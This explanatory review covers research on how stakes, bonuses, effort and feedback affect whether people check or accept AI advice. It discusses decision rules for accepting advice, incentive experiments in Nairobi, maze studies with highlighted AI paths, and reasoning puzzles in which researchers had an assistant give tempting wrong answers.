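# How motivation and stakes affect whether people check AI advice

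## Motivation, stakes and the cost of thinking

Many people now make decisions using *AI advice*, an answer or recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that they are free to accept or reject. They can think the problem through themselves, check the advice against another source, or accept it without doing either. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study which of these people do, and much of that research concerns motivation. Thinking and checking are slow and tiring, so we might expect people to do more of both when a mistake would harm them or when they enjoy the effort.

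A tenant who wants to move out asks a chatbot how much notice the lease requires, and the chatbot answers one month. Finding the right clause in the lease would take ten minutes. If the lease requires two months and the tenant accepts the chatbot's answer, this is *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong AI advice. If one month is right but the tenant distrusts chatbots and gives two months' notice to be safe, this is *underreliance*, which means rejecting right AI advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

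The *stakes* are how much a person gains from a right decision and loses from a wrong one, here roughly a month's rent. *Extrinsic motivation* comes from an outside consequence, such as pay, a penalty, reputation or, in this case, the rent. *Intrinsic motivation* comes from interest in the task or enjoyment of it, as with someone who likes reading contracts. Psychologists measure a general form of intrinsic motivation with a questionnaire on *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. *Personal investment* is how far a person treats the decision as their own, through responsibility, reputation or care about the outcome. The tenant has more of it than a friend who looks up the answer as a favour. One source of personal investment is *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone else, such as the flatmates who would share the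 extra rent.

A person overrelies on an AI whenever they accept a wrong answer, even if accepting it was reasonable. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten and nothing distinguishes its bad answers from its good ones. Accepting every answer is sensible, but the person still overrelies one time in ten. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, would not call this reliance appropriate, because the person is merely complying. Under the definition they favour, the person must be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. That takes both knowledge and effort, and motivation directly increases only effort.

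### Intuition, deliberation and persuasion

Psychologists often divide reasoning into two kinds of process. *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) describes Type 1 processes as starting automatically in response to something a person sees or hears, and Type 2 processes as deliberate, using working memory (what a person can hold in mind at once) and able to override the first answer. For example, in a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten comes to mind at once, but the right answer is five, and reaching it usually takes some *deliberation*, meaning slow, effortful reasoning.

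With AI advice, the first answer may come from a machine rather than from intuition, but the person still has to decide whether to check it. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) offered a theory of when people think carefully about the arguments in a persuasive message. They call this careful thought "elaboration", and how much of it a person does depends on motivation and ability. Motivation depends on factors such as the personal relevance of the topic, personal responsibility and need for cognition. Ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge, distraction and whether the message is comprehensible. People who have both motivation and ability tend to judge a message by its arguments (the central route). People who lack either one rely on a simple cue, such as the expertise of the source (the peripheral route). The two routes are ends of a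 continuum, and most people are somewhere in between most of the time.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had already tested the idea in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam. Half the students heard that the change might come the following year, and half that it might come in ten years, after they had left. The researchers also varied the arguments (statistics and data, or anecdotes and opinions) and the supposed source (a commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school).

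Students who might have to sit the exam were influenced by the quality of the arguments. They scored about 0.6 on a standardised attitude scale after strong arguments and between −0.4 and −0.6 after weak ones, and the source made no significant difference. Students who would not have to sit the exam were influenced more by the source. After the same weak arguments, they scored 0.25 if the source was the commission and −0.64 if it was the high school class. This is evidence that personal stakes change what people attend to, but it doesn't show that stakes improve their judgement, because an opinion about an exam is neither right nor wrong.

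AI advice usually includes reasons and comes from a source with a reputation. According to the elaboration likelihood model, higher stakes should shift people's attention from the reputation to the reasons, provided they can follow the reasons. A tenant who cares a great deal about a lease but cannot understand legal language still has to trust the source. Petty and Cacioppo also warn that scrutiny can be biased. A person may think hard mainly to defend their initial opinion, in which case more motivation leads to more thought but no better judgement.

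### When accepting pays

Economists would say the tenant has to decide whether the benefit of reading for ten minutes is worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis note that psychologists call this weighing of benefits against mental work "cognitive effort discounting". *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a rule for accepting AI advice, building on an earlier framework by Bansal and colleagues.

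In their model a person sees the AI's answer and then either accepts it or solves the problem alone. A right final answer earns a reward *g* and a wrong one costs a penalty *b*. Solving alone also costs *c*, the *effort cost*: what thinking costs a person in time and mental strain, expressed on the same scale as the reward. The person pays *c* whether or not the answer turns out right. On average, then, the two options are worth:

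Accept: P(AI right) × g − P(AI wrong) × b

Solve: P(own answer right) × g − P(own answer wrong) × b − c

The chance of being wrong is one minus the chance of being right. So accepting is worth P(AI right) × (g + b) − b, and solving is worth P(own answer right) × (g + b) − b − c. The −b appears on both sides and drops out. Dividing what remains by (g + b) gives the rule. A person who wants the highest average payoff accepts when

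P(AI right) ≥ P(own answer right) − c/(g + b)

The sum g + b represents the stakes, the whole difference in value between being right and being wrong. The AI can be less accurate than the person by up to c/(g + b) and accepting its advice is still worthwhile, because doing so saves effort. Holstein and colleagues stress that even a rational person who knows both accuracies exactly will defer to a somewhat less accurate AI. They call this overreliance too, though here the term means relying on an AI that is less likely than the person to be right, whether or not a particular answer is wrong.

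Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the effort of thinking costs 2 cents. With 10 cents at stake, the handicap is 2/10, or 0.20, and the person accepts any AI that is right more than 50% of the time. With a dollar at stake, the handicap shrinks to 2/100, or 0.02, and the AI must be right more than 68% of the time. The table gives the average payoff in cents for two AIs, assuming the whole stake is a reward and there is no penalty.

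| At stake | Accept an AI that is right 60% of the time | Accept an AI that is right 80% of the time | Solve alone (right 70% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 dollar | 60 | 80 | 68 |

With 10 cents at stake, the person does best to accept even the worse AI's answer, but with a dollar at stake, they would do better to solve the problem alone than to accept it. Accepting the better AI's answer is the best choice in both rows, and would be at any stakes, because solving the problem alone takes more effort and is less likely to give the right answer.

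So higher stakes should make people more selective without turning them against an AI that is better than they are. Most AI systems are better than a given person on some questions and worse on others, and some display how confident they are in each answer. A person with more to lose should reject more of the unreliable answers and still accept the reliable ones. If people under high stakes reject all kinds of answers more often, including good ones, then something outside the rule is affecting their decisions.

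The handicap shrinks as the stakes grow, but it reaches zero only if thinking takes no effort. In the example, the person rejects an AI that is right 60% of the time once the stakes reach 20 cents, and one that is right 69% of the time once they reach 2 dollars. Only the ratio of effort to stakes matters, so making the effort ten times smaller has the same effect as making the stakes ten times larger. If a link to the right clause of the lease cuts the effort that much, it should make the tenant as diligent as a tenfold rent would.

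### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that people know both accuracies. In practice they have to guess, and if they guess badly, the reassuring result about good AIs may not hold. Suppose the person in the example is right 70% of the time but believes it is 90%. With 10 cents at stake, this person accepts an AI that is right 85% of the time, because the threshold is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. With a dollar at stake, the threshold rises to 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so the person rejects the same AI, works alone and does worse. Higher stakes can therefore increase underreliance among overconfident people.

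People have trouble judging the AI as well. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on about half of them. After each question the participants rated how hard it must have been for the chatbot. Those who thought a question was too hard for it tended to reject its answer, and the tendency was nearly as strong when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. (They gave the rating after answering, so some of them may simply have been justifying a choice they had already made.)

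The rule also leaves out a third option, which is to check the AI's answer. A person who doubts an answer may prefer this, since checking an answer often takes less effort than working one out. Suppose that in the earlier case, with 10 cents at stake and an AI that is right 60% of the time, a check costs 1 cent and always reveals a wrong answer, after which the person can still solve the problem for 2 cents. If the person is no less accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong than on the others, checking brings in 7 cents on average, compared with 6 for accepting and 5 for solving alone. Under the accept-or-solve rule, this person would accept the answer without checking it. The need for a third option is even clearer in the tenant's case, because people don't work out notice periods from first principles.

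Some recent models do include checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population whose members can solve a problem alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it at a cost that includes correcting any mistake they find. It treats overreliance as a shift across the whole population from verifying to accepting. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), advice changes a person's beliefs, and the person then chooses how much more information to gather, at a cost, by means such as reading records or running tests. Advice may not improve decisions in this model, because a plausible answer may make someone sure enough to stop looking, and the information they would have found might have been worth more than the answer.

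For people who enjoy the effort, *c* is close to zero or even negative. If solving the problem is worth 2 cents of fun, the sign of the handicap flips, and with 10 cents at stake the person accepts only an AI that is right at least 90% of the time. In theory, then, people who enjoy thinking are harder to persuade, which protects them from bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice. Whether people who score high on need for cognition behave this way has to be tested in experiments.

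A last simplification is that the penalty for a mistake is the same whether the person or the AI made it. In an office, an employee who wrongly overrules the AI may be blamed more than one who follows its bad advice, or less, depending on the employer. Accountability could therefore make people more or less likely to follow the AI's advice.

### Very high stakes without an AI

The rule treats a person's own accuracy as fixed. But people who try harder might also get more answers right, and then higher stakes would help in two ways. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports what is probably the best test of this, though it did not involve AI. The participants were 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford bonuses large enough to matter. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus. For the next two, students in some sessions could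 earn up to 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a right answer, and those in other sessions could earn up to 13,000 (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

The questions tested for four well-known types of mistake. Some were puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Others asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, and people tend to forget how rare the disease is when they answer. A third type, the Wason selection task, asked which of four cards the student had to turn over to test an if-then rule. The last type asked for numerical estimates just after the student had seen an irrelevant number.

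The large bonus led students to spend 39% longer on each question than those with the small bonus, about 72 seconds more, and the increase appeared in every task. The extra time improved their accuracy only slightly. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the share of right answers rose from 38% to about 48%. Nothing else improved by a statistically detectable amount, and even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. The data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points for the questions in abstract form, but for the versions in everyday language, a gain as large as the one on the Cognitive Reflection Test remains possible.

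The results surprised the experts whom Enke and colleagues had asked for forecasts. These 68 people, most of them researchers in experimental economics, expected performance to improve on average by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. The students do not seem to have noticed how badly they were doing, and this kind of overconfidence undermines the acceptance rule. They rated their confidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test at 6.2 out of 7, although only 39% of all answers were correct, and the size of the bonus hardly changed these ratings.

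The researchers argue that most of these problems require the right way of looking at them, which trying harder does not supply. Across the whole experiment, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. The bat-and-ball problem is different because its tempting answer is easy to disprove. If the ball costs 10, the bat costs 110, and together they cost 120. Anyone who adds up the prices will see that something is wrong. The mammogram question has no such quick test.

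If the same holds for AI advice, high stakes should help most when a quick check would expose a wrong answer, and least when spotting the error takes expertise the person lacks. This is an extrapolation, because the students in Nairobi had no adviser or reference sources, and a motivated person with a browser has more ways to turn effort into accuracy.

Students spent no more time on questions with the small bonus than on questions with no bonus. The comparison is imperfect because the questions with no bonus always came first, but it is a reason for caution about studies in which "high stakes" means a few extra cents.

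### How researchers measure deliberation

Researchers can't observe deliberation directly, so they most often infer it from how long people take to decide. But people are slow for many reasons, and *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows how easily this inference can mislead. In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between keeping more money and giving more to someone else. The selfish choices were faster, at 2.8 seconds against 3.1, which could suggest that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes thought. But people decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close, and this experiment happened to include more choices in which the selfish option was clearly more attractive. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for strength of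 preference.

So a person who takes a long time over AI advice may be checking it or may just be torn. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of such methods, adds that even the faster of two groups may have taken long enough to deliberate. The Nairobi result is safer than most because the large bonus was assigned to sessions at random and both groups faced the same kinds of question, so the bonus must have caused the extra minutes. But participants may have spent some of those minutes rereading or worrying.

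Researchers can also look at whether people ask for advice in the first place. In experiments that the researcher Steven Shaw described to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, participants could open ChatGPT while answering reasoning questions, and did so more than half the time. Someone who doesn't open it may have worked the problem out or guessed carelessly, and the data look the same either way. Someone who does open it may be checking an answer they already have.

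Researchers can also measure the *override rate*, the share of consulted AI answers that a person rejects. In the experiments Shaw described, people adopted the AI's wrong answers over 80% of the time, so their override rate for those answers was below 20%. The rate means little unless we know how many of the answers should have been rejected. If an AI is wrong half the time, someone who rejects 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has an override rate of 40%. Someone who rejects 40% of each has the same rate, but only the first person rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of two other measures, the share of cases in which people agree with an AI and the share in which they switch to its answer. Eight of their 22 studies report the first measure, and eight report the second.

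The usual remedy is to count right and wrong advice separately, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. That still leaves agreement by coincidence, because a person who accepts a right answer may already have had it in mind. Twenty of the 22 studies therefore had people commit to their own answer before seeing the advice. This is a drawback for studying motivation, because it makes everyone think about the problem first, when the point was to find out who would have chosen to.

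Yazan and colleagues came closer to recording checking itself by having participants install a browser extension that logged which sites they opened during the quiz. Of the 199 people, 82 visited non-AI websites on all six questions and 63 never visited one. The number of such visits did not predict whether people got the answers right. A visit is good evidence that someone looked for information, but they may have skimmed the page, or read it carefully and believed the chatbot anyway.

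## Maze experiments with small and large bonuses

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct test of whether people overrely less on AI when a right answer is worth more to them. In five experiments, 731 online workers solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers concluded that overreliance is at least partly a "strategic choice", in which people accept more wrong advice when checking is hard work and less when they have more to gain from being right. Later experiments have qualified this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), for example, people who could get AI advice gave only slightly more right answers when money depended on their accuracy.

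### Bias or choice

Earlier researchers had mostly attributed overreliance to fixed features of human thinking. Some blamed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Others blamed misplaced trust, because even a poor explanation can make an AI look competent. In several experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations accepted its wrong answers at least as often as people who didn't, although designers had hoped explanations would help people notice bad answers. Both theories fitted this result. Forcing people to think, for instance by making them wait before they saw the explanation, helped but also led them to reject more right answers.

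Vasconcelos and colleagues noticed that in those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people answered a reading-comprehension question, and the explanation was nearly as demanding as the passage. In another, people guessed the calories in food from a photo, and the explanation was a list of guesses for the individual ingredients. People who have to redo the work to check it may reasonably not bother. They also don't overrely on AI everywhere, and rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss.

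If people weigh the effort of checking AI advice against the reward, they should overrely on it less when checking is easier or the reward is larger. This reasoning extends the acceptance rule by adding checking as an option.

### The mazes

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, only one of them correct. Easy mazes measured 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The AI was simulated. The researchers fixed its suggestions in advance and made 80% of them correct, close to the 83.5% that people scored in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

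Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they had been right. In the main part they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The researchers wanted to keep trust from affecting the results, so they gave the AI no name or personality and stressed that participants could reject its suggestions. Someone who picked exits at random would accept 25% of the wrong suggestions.

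### One cent or fifty

Study 4 tested the effect of money. All 114 participants worked on hard mazes, half of them with the highlighted path and half without it. Everyone did half of the mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents, with the order of the halves randomized. The paper's description implies 16 mazes per person, four of them with wrong suggestions. If so, a perfect score was worth 8 cents in the low-bonus half and $4 in the high-bonus half, which matched the usual pay for a whole session.

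People overrelied less for the larger bonus. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), almost certainly in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were about 2.5 times as high for 1 cent as for 50 cents, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3 times. The appendix doesn't name the scale, but an earlier version of the research, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (XAI means explainable AI), has nearly the same estimates for other comparisons from models that use log-odds.

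The percentage-point drop depends on how often a person accepts wrong suggestions for the small bonus. Someone who accepts 67% of them for 1 cent would accept about 44% for 50 cents, and someone who accepts 27% would accept about 13%. These starting rates are roughly those in Study 1 for hard mazes without and with the highlighted path. At these rates, the larger bonus would prevent about a third to a half of the errors.

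Highlighting the path had a larger effect than paying people fifty times as much. In Study 4, its estimated effect was 2.47 on the log-odds scale, which means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 12 times as high without the highlighted path as with it.

### Making errors easier to see

The first three studies varied the effort and offered no bonus. Study 1 compared the three maze sizes, with and without the highlighted path, in 340 people. The table shows roughly what the 2022 estimates imply for a typical participant.

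| Maze | Wrong suggestions accepted, exit only | Wrong suggestions accepted, path highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | under 1% | under 1% |
| Medium | 20% | 9% |
| Hard | 67% | 27% |

Overreliance rose steeply with difficulty. Highlighting clearly reduced it on the hard mazes, but the difference on the medium ones could be due to chance. On the easy mazes, hardly anyone accepted a wrong suggestion, so there was little overreliance for highlighting to reduce. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the easy mazes as further support for their theory, since a highlighted path saves little effort when the maze is easy. That support is weak because, with so little overreliance to reduce, a theory based on bias would predict the same result.

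In Study 2, another 170 people got the path in words (such as "left, up, right"). They overrelied more than people who saw it highlighted, and about as much as people who saw no path at all, so the mere presence of an explanation neither helped nor misled them. Study 3 was designed to make errors obvious on the hard mazes. In one version the highlighting stopped when the path hit a wall, and in another it turned blue from that point on. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice once they can see that it is wrong, though the group was small and the blue worked much like an error message because it appeared only when the AI was wrong.

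*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a later experiment with a similar task, in which 264 people saw an AI's suggestion while looking for the shortest path through a network. Even a partial explanation reduced overreliance.

### What an easier check is worth

If people weigh effort against money, they should be willing to give up some pay for an easier check. Study 5 measured how much, by adapting a psychological test of cognitive effort discounting. The 76 participants chose between two ways of doing a maze. They could see only the AI's suggested exit and earn 100 credits, or see an explanation as well and earn 50. If a participant chose the 100 credits, the offer for the version with the explanation rose to 75. If they chose the explanation, it fell to 25. After five such choices, the offer should be close to the point at which the participant doesn't mind either way,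 and the gap between that offer and 100 credits is what the explanation is worth to them. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't always narrow in on that point, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute amounts.)

On medium mazes, participants gave up about 25 credits for the highlighted path and only 7 for written directions. In a separate comparison, they valued the highlighted path at about 27 credits on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones. People therefore paid most for the help that saved the most work. On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so participants valued the highlighted path at about 2.5 cents, which they earned in 8 seconds at the study's basic rate of pay.

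This fits the theory, but it doesn't show why people paid for the path. Some may have wanted to check the answer, and others may have found the path reassuring. The researchers did not test whether the participants who paid most for it also caught the most errors.

The bonus amounts also suggest that money was only part of participants' motivation. In Study 4 the AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so checking could earn a participant at most about a quarter of the bonus on average, or 0.25 cents per maze at the low rate and 12.5 cents at the high rate. Suppose a participant would want a few cents for the effort of checking a highlighted path. If they cared only about pay, they would never check for the small bonus and always check for the large one. Participants' actual behavior changed much less than that. In Study 1, which offered no bonus, people with the highlighted path still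 rejected most of the wrong suggestions on hard mazes. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, although need for cognition did not predict how much the highlighting helped on the hard ones.

The simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* allows for such gradual responses. Its simulated people are more likely to pick the option with the highest payoff when its advantage is larger, and a separate number sets how strongly that advantage affects their choice.

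### How far the bonus result goes

Study 4 is good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable. The same people accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the same AI when a right answer paid more, so differences in trust between people can't explain the result. Overreliance could still come from a bias such as anchoring, which might be strong when people glance at a maze and weaker when they study it. A bonus would then reduce overreliance by weakening the bias. The result also doesn't show that people consciously calculate, and the 2022 version calls the choice "unconscious". Holstein and colleagues later went further and argued that the incentives are at fault.

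The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because everyone saw both bonuses. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design, reasoning that people judge a sum of money against a reference point. *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability* (Li, Vriens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people put more effort into earning the same reward when the other rewards around it were small. Fifty cents may have looked generous next to 1 cent, and people who started at 50 cents may have stopped trying when the bonus fell to 1 cent. Someone who sees only one level of stakes, as most people do in a given job, might respond less.

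Comparing different people on their first half alone would avoid this problem, but the published model combines both halves. It also assumes that the bonus affected everyone equally, which may make the interval too narrow. The preregistration, the plan that researchers file before collecting data, did not specify that the two bonuses would come in separate blocks. This departure, which Vasconcelos and colleagues disclose in a footnote, is small but concerns the feature of the design that matters most here.

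The bonus analysis covers only the mazes on which the AI was wrong, and it counts whether people rejected the suggestion. A participant who sees the suggested path go through a wall and guesses another exit has avoided overreliance, but is probably still wrong. So we can't tell from this analysis whether the larger bonus led to more right answers overall, or to more rejections of good advice. Highlighting did increase accuracy on the hard mazes in Study 1.

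The biggest obstacle to generalising from the maze is that its answers can be checked with certainty. An answer was wrong if its path went through a wall and right otherwise. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the maze "unusual" for this reason. They compared 29 cases from earlier studies in which an AI explained its advice. The explanation let people verify the answer in only five, including the maze, and those were the only five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. Most of the others involved judgements such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a review was fake. There, the explanation showed which details had influenced the AI, and those details can be sensible even when the advice is wrong.

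An explanation that is easy to read but doesn't settle the question can make people worse at judging AI answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about documents. Those who also got an AI-written explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors than those who had only the document.

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two similar experiments with a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant text highlighted. The effects looked small, and they stopped both experiments early. They think the hard version was too easy, because people could skim five paragraphs for keywords almost as quickly as one. That may be right, but it means the theory got its clearest support from a task chosen to suit it.

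In the Stanford HAI article *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos describes the bonus as a useful proxy for other benefits, such as the satisfaction of doing a task well. This seems plausible for tasks that people can check. A judge deciding on bail has far more at stake than 50 cents, but cannot find out for certain, even with extra effort, whether the defendant will reoffend.

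## Reasoning puzzles with an assistant that is sometimes wrong

In the maze experiments, only the AI's suggestion drew people towards a wrong exit. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports the experiments Shaw described to Knowledge at Wharton, used reasoning puzzles that already had a tempting wrong answer, and a chat assistant that sometimes gave that answer. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the other participants, but when the advice was wrong they still scored well below what they could achieve alone.

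### The puzzles and the assistant

*Text S1. Cognitive Reflection Test* reproduces a classic puzzle about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day. If the patch takes 48 days to cover a whole lake, how long does it take to cover half of it? The answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles from half the lake to all of it on the last day. Many people think of 24 days, because 24 is half of 48, but a patch that covered half the lake on day 24 would cover all of it on day 25. As with the bat and ball, testing the tempting answer shows that it is wrong.

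Shaw and Nave gave each participant seven puzzles of this kind, reworded because many people have seen the famous versions. Participants typed in their answers. Most also had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use as much as they liked or ignore.

The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant how to answer each puzzle. It gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. A participant who asked about the lily pads might read a confident argument for 24 days. On every other subject the assistant worked normally. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw mentions Winston Churchill and Pokémon cards as subjects people could have asked about.

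The experiments let participants choose whether to ask the assistant, which avoids a drawback of studies that make everyone answer alone before seeing the advice. Shaw thinks other researchers should offer the same choice, because showing someone an AI's answer is different from letting them decide whether to ask for it (reported in Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

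### What counts as surrender

Shaw and Nave looked for what they call *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer "with minimal scrutiny" in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a limited task, such as giving a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Surrender describes how a person accepts advice, whereas overreliance means only that they accepted wrong advice. Someone can surrender to a right answer and benefit, and the researchers agree that deferring to a more accurate system may be the best choice.

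*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) adopts the term for students who spent less time on maths problems, and learned less from them, because of generative AI. Study time alone can't show whether those students gave up reasoning or handed the AI only the tedious parts.

In the puzzle experiments, it is just as hard to observe whether people scrutinized the advice. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consults the assistant, gets a wrong answer and submits it. Across the three experiments, when people consulted an assistant that was wrong, they submitted its answer 73% of the time, rejected it and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7% of the time. The 73% includes people who had thought of the tempting answer before they opened the chat and took the assistant's reply as confirmation, as well as anyone who read the explanation closely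 and found it convincing.

### How much the wrong answers cost

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who worked without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 could consult the assistant, and they got 71.0% right on puzzles where its answer was right and 31.5% where its answer was wrong. These scores include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When people did consult the assistant, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

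That last figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many of these people would have been wrong anyway. A rough estimate of how many comes from the puzzles on which the assistant was right. People opened the chat on 54.4% of those puzzles and nearly always followed its advice, which accounts for about 50 of the 71 percentage points. The other 21 points came from the 45.6% of puzzles on which people left the chat closed, so they got about 45% of those right. People without the assistant scored almost exactly the same. This suggests that the people who asked for help were no weaker than the rest and would also have got about 46% right alone.

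For every 100 puzzles on which people consulted an assistant that was wrong, they followed its advice on about 80. On about 54 of those, they would have been wrong without it, usually with the same tempting answer. On the other 26 or so, they would have been right without it. That is a large share of the roughly 46 puzzles they would have got right on their own.

Even so, the assistant helped people on average. It was right about half the time, slightly more often than they were, and their overall score with it was about 51%. Under the acceptance rule, someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones should accept them all. Participants also had no reason to suspect that the researchers had tampered with it, and they may have expected it to be right far more than half the time because of their experience with ChatGPT elsewhere. The best argument that they relied on it too much is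 that its answers were easy to check.

The assistant made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who didn't. People who faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, but they answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the assistant may have affected their answers. Those who did better on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, which fits Petty and Cacioppo's view that careful thought requires ability as well as motivation.

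### Pay and feedback together

Study 3 tested whether motivation would help. Its 450 online participants had the assistant for six puzzles and worked without it on one, which came at a random point. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and immediately learned whether each answer was right. The rest got no bonus and no feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
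|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Score when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Score without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Score when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With the bonus and feedback, people accepted right advice about 35 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with only about 8 points without them. They rejected more of the wrong advice and still accepted the right advice, as they should under the acceptance rule when the stakes rise.

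The group with the bonus and feedback scored higher in every condition, but its advantage was largest on the puzzle without the assistant. When the assistant was wrong, the group without the bonus scored about 12 points below its unaided score (42.4 − 30.7), and the group with it scored about 19 points below (64.2 − 45.5). So motivation, or at least this combination of pay and feedback, raised scores overall but did not remove the harm of bad advice.

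The growth from 12 to 19 points may be due to chance, because each person answered only one puzzle without the assistant. Going by the published standard errors, the 7-point difference is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. A pooled analysis of the three experiments implies that the shortfall grew by less than 4 points. People who solve more puzzles also have more right answers to lose, and the loss was nearly the same share of the unaided score in both groups, at 28% and 29%. It is safer to conclude that the harm didn't shrink than that it grew.

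It may seem strange that people could reject twice as much wrong advice and still lose so much to it. The likely reason is that more of them were solving the puzzles themselves. Someone who has worked out that the answer is 47 days will reject 24 and agree with 47, without having judged the assistant at all. The unaided score rose by 22 points, and so did the override rate for wrong advice, which is roughly what we would see if the extra solvers rejected the bad answers and everyone else behaved as before. (The match is only suggestive. The override rate covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, and the bonus and feedback may have changed who opened it.)

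Good advice helped people with the bonus and feedback less, since they needed it less. It raised their score by 17 points over working alone, compared with 26 points for people without the bonus. Across right and wrong advice combined, people without the bonus scored 49.6% with the assistant, about 7 points better than alone. People with the bonus and feedback scored 63.3%, about 1 point worse than alone. They were right more often than the assistant, so it could help them only if they recognised its bad answers, and they still accepted 58% of those. Participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right, so their confidence was little help in spotting bad answers.

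### Which of the two mattered

The main flaw in Study 3 is that the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, so we can't tell which made the difference. Feedback alone might have been enough. The wrong answer to these puzzles feels right, and someone who has just been told they got one wrong knows to look for a trick in the next. They may also learn from the feedback that the assistant makes mistakes.

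Shaw and Nave included feedback to test whether people follow the assistant because they think it is accurate. If so, evidence of its mistakes should make them follow it less. Whether money matters is a separate question, but the two are easy to confuse. Shaw's explanation of the experiment on the call hosted by The Capitol Forum mentioned the payment for right answers but not the feedback.

The Nairobi experiment, which gave students no feedback, suggests that 20 cents would have raised scores less without it. Enke and colleagues report that students spent no extra time on the questions when offered a small bonus, with the purchasing power of about $23.50 in the United States. The large bonus, equivalent to about $2,350, raised scores on this type of puzzle by only about 10 points, whereas the unaided score in Study 3 rose by 22. The participants and the wording were different, but it would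 be odd if 20 cents a puzzle alone achieved twice as much as a month's income. Feedback can also correct overconfidence, which even the large bonus left almost unchanged.

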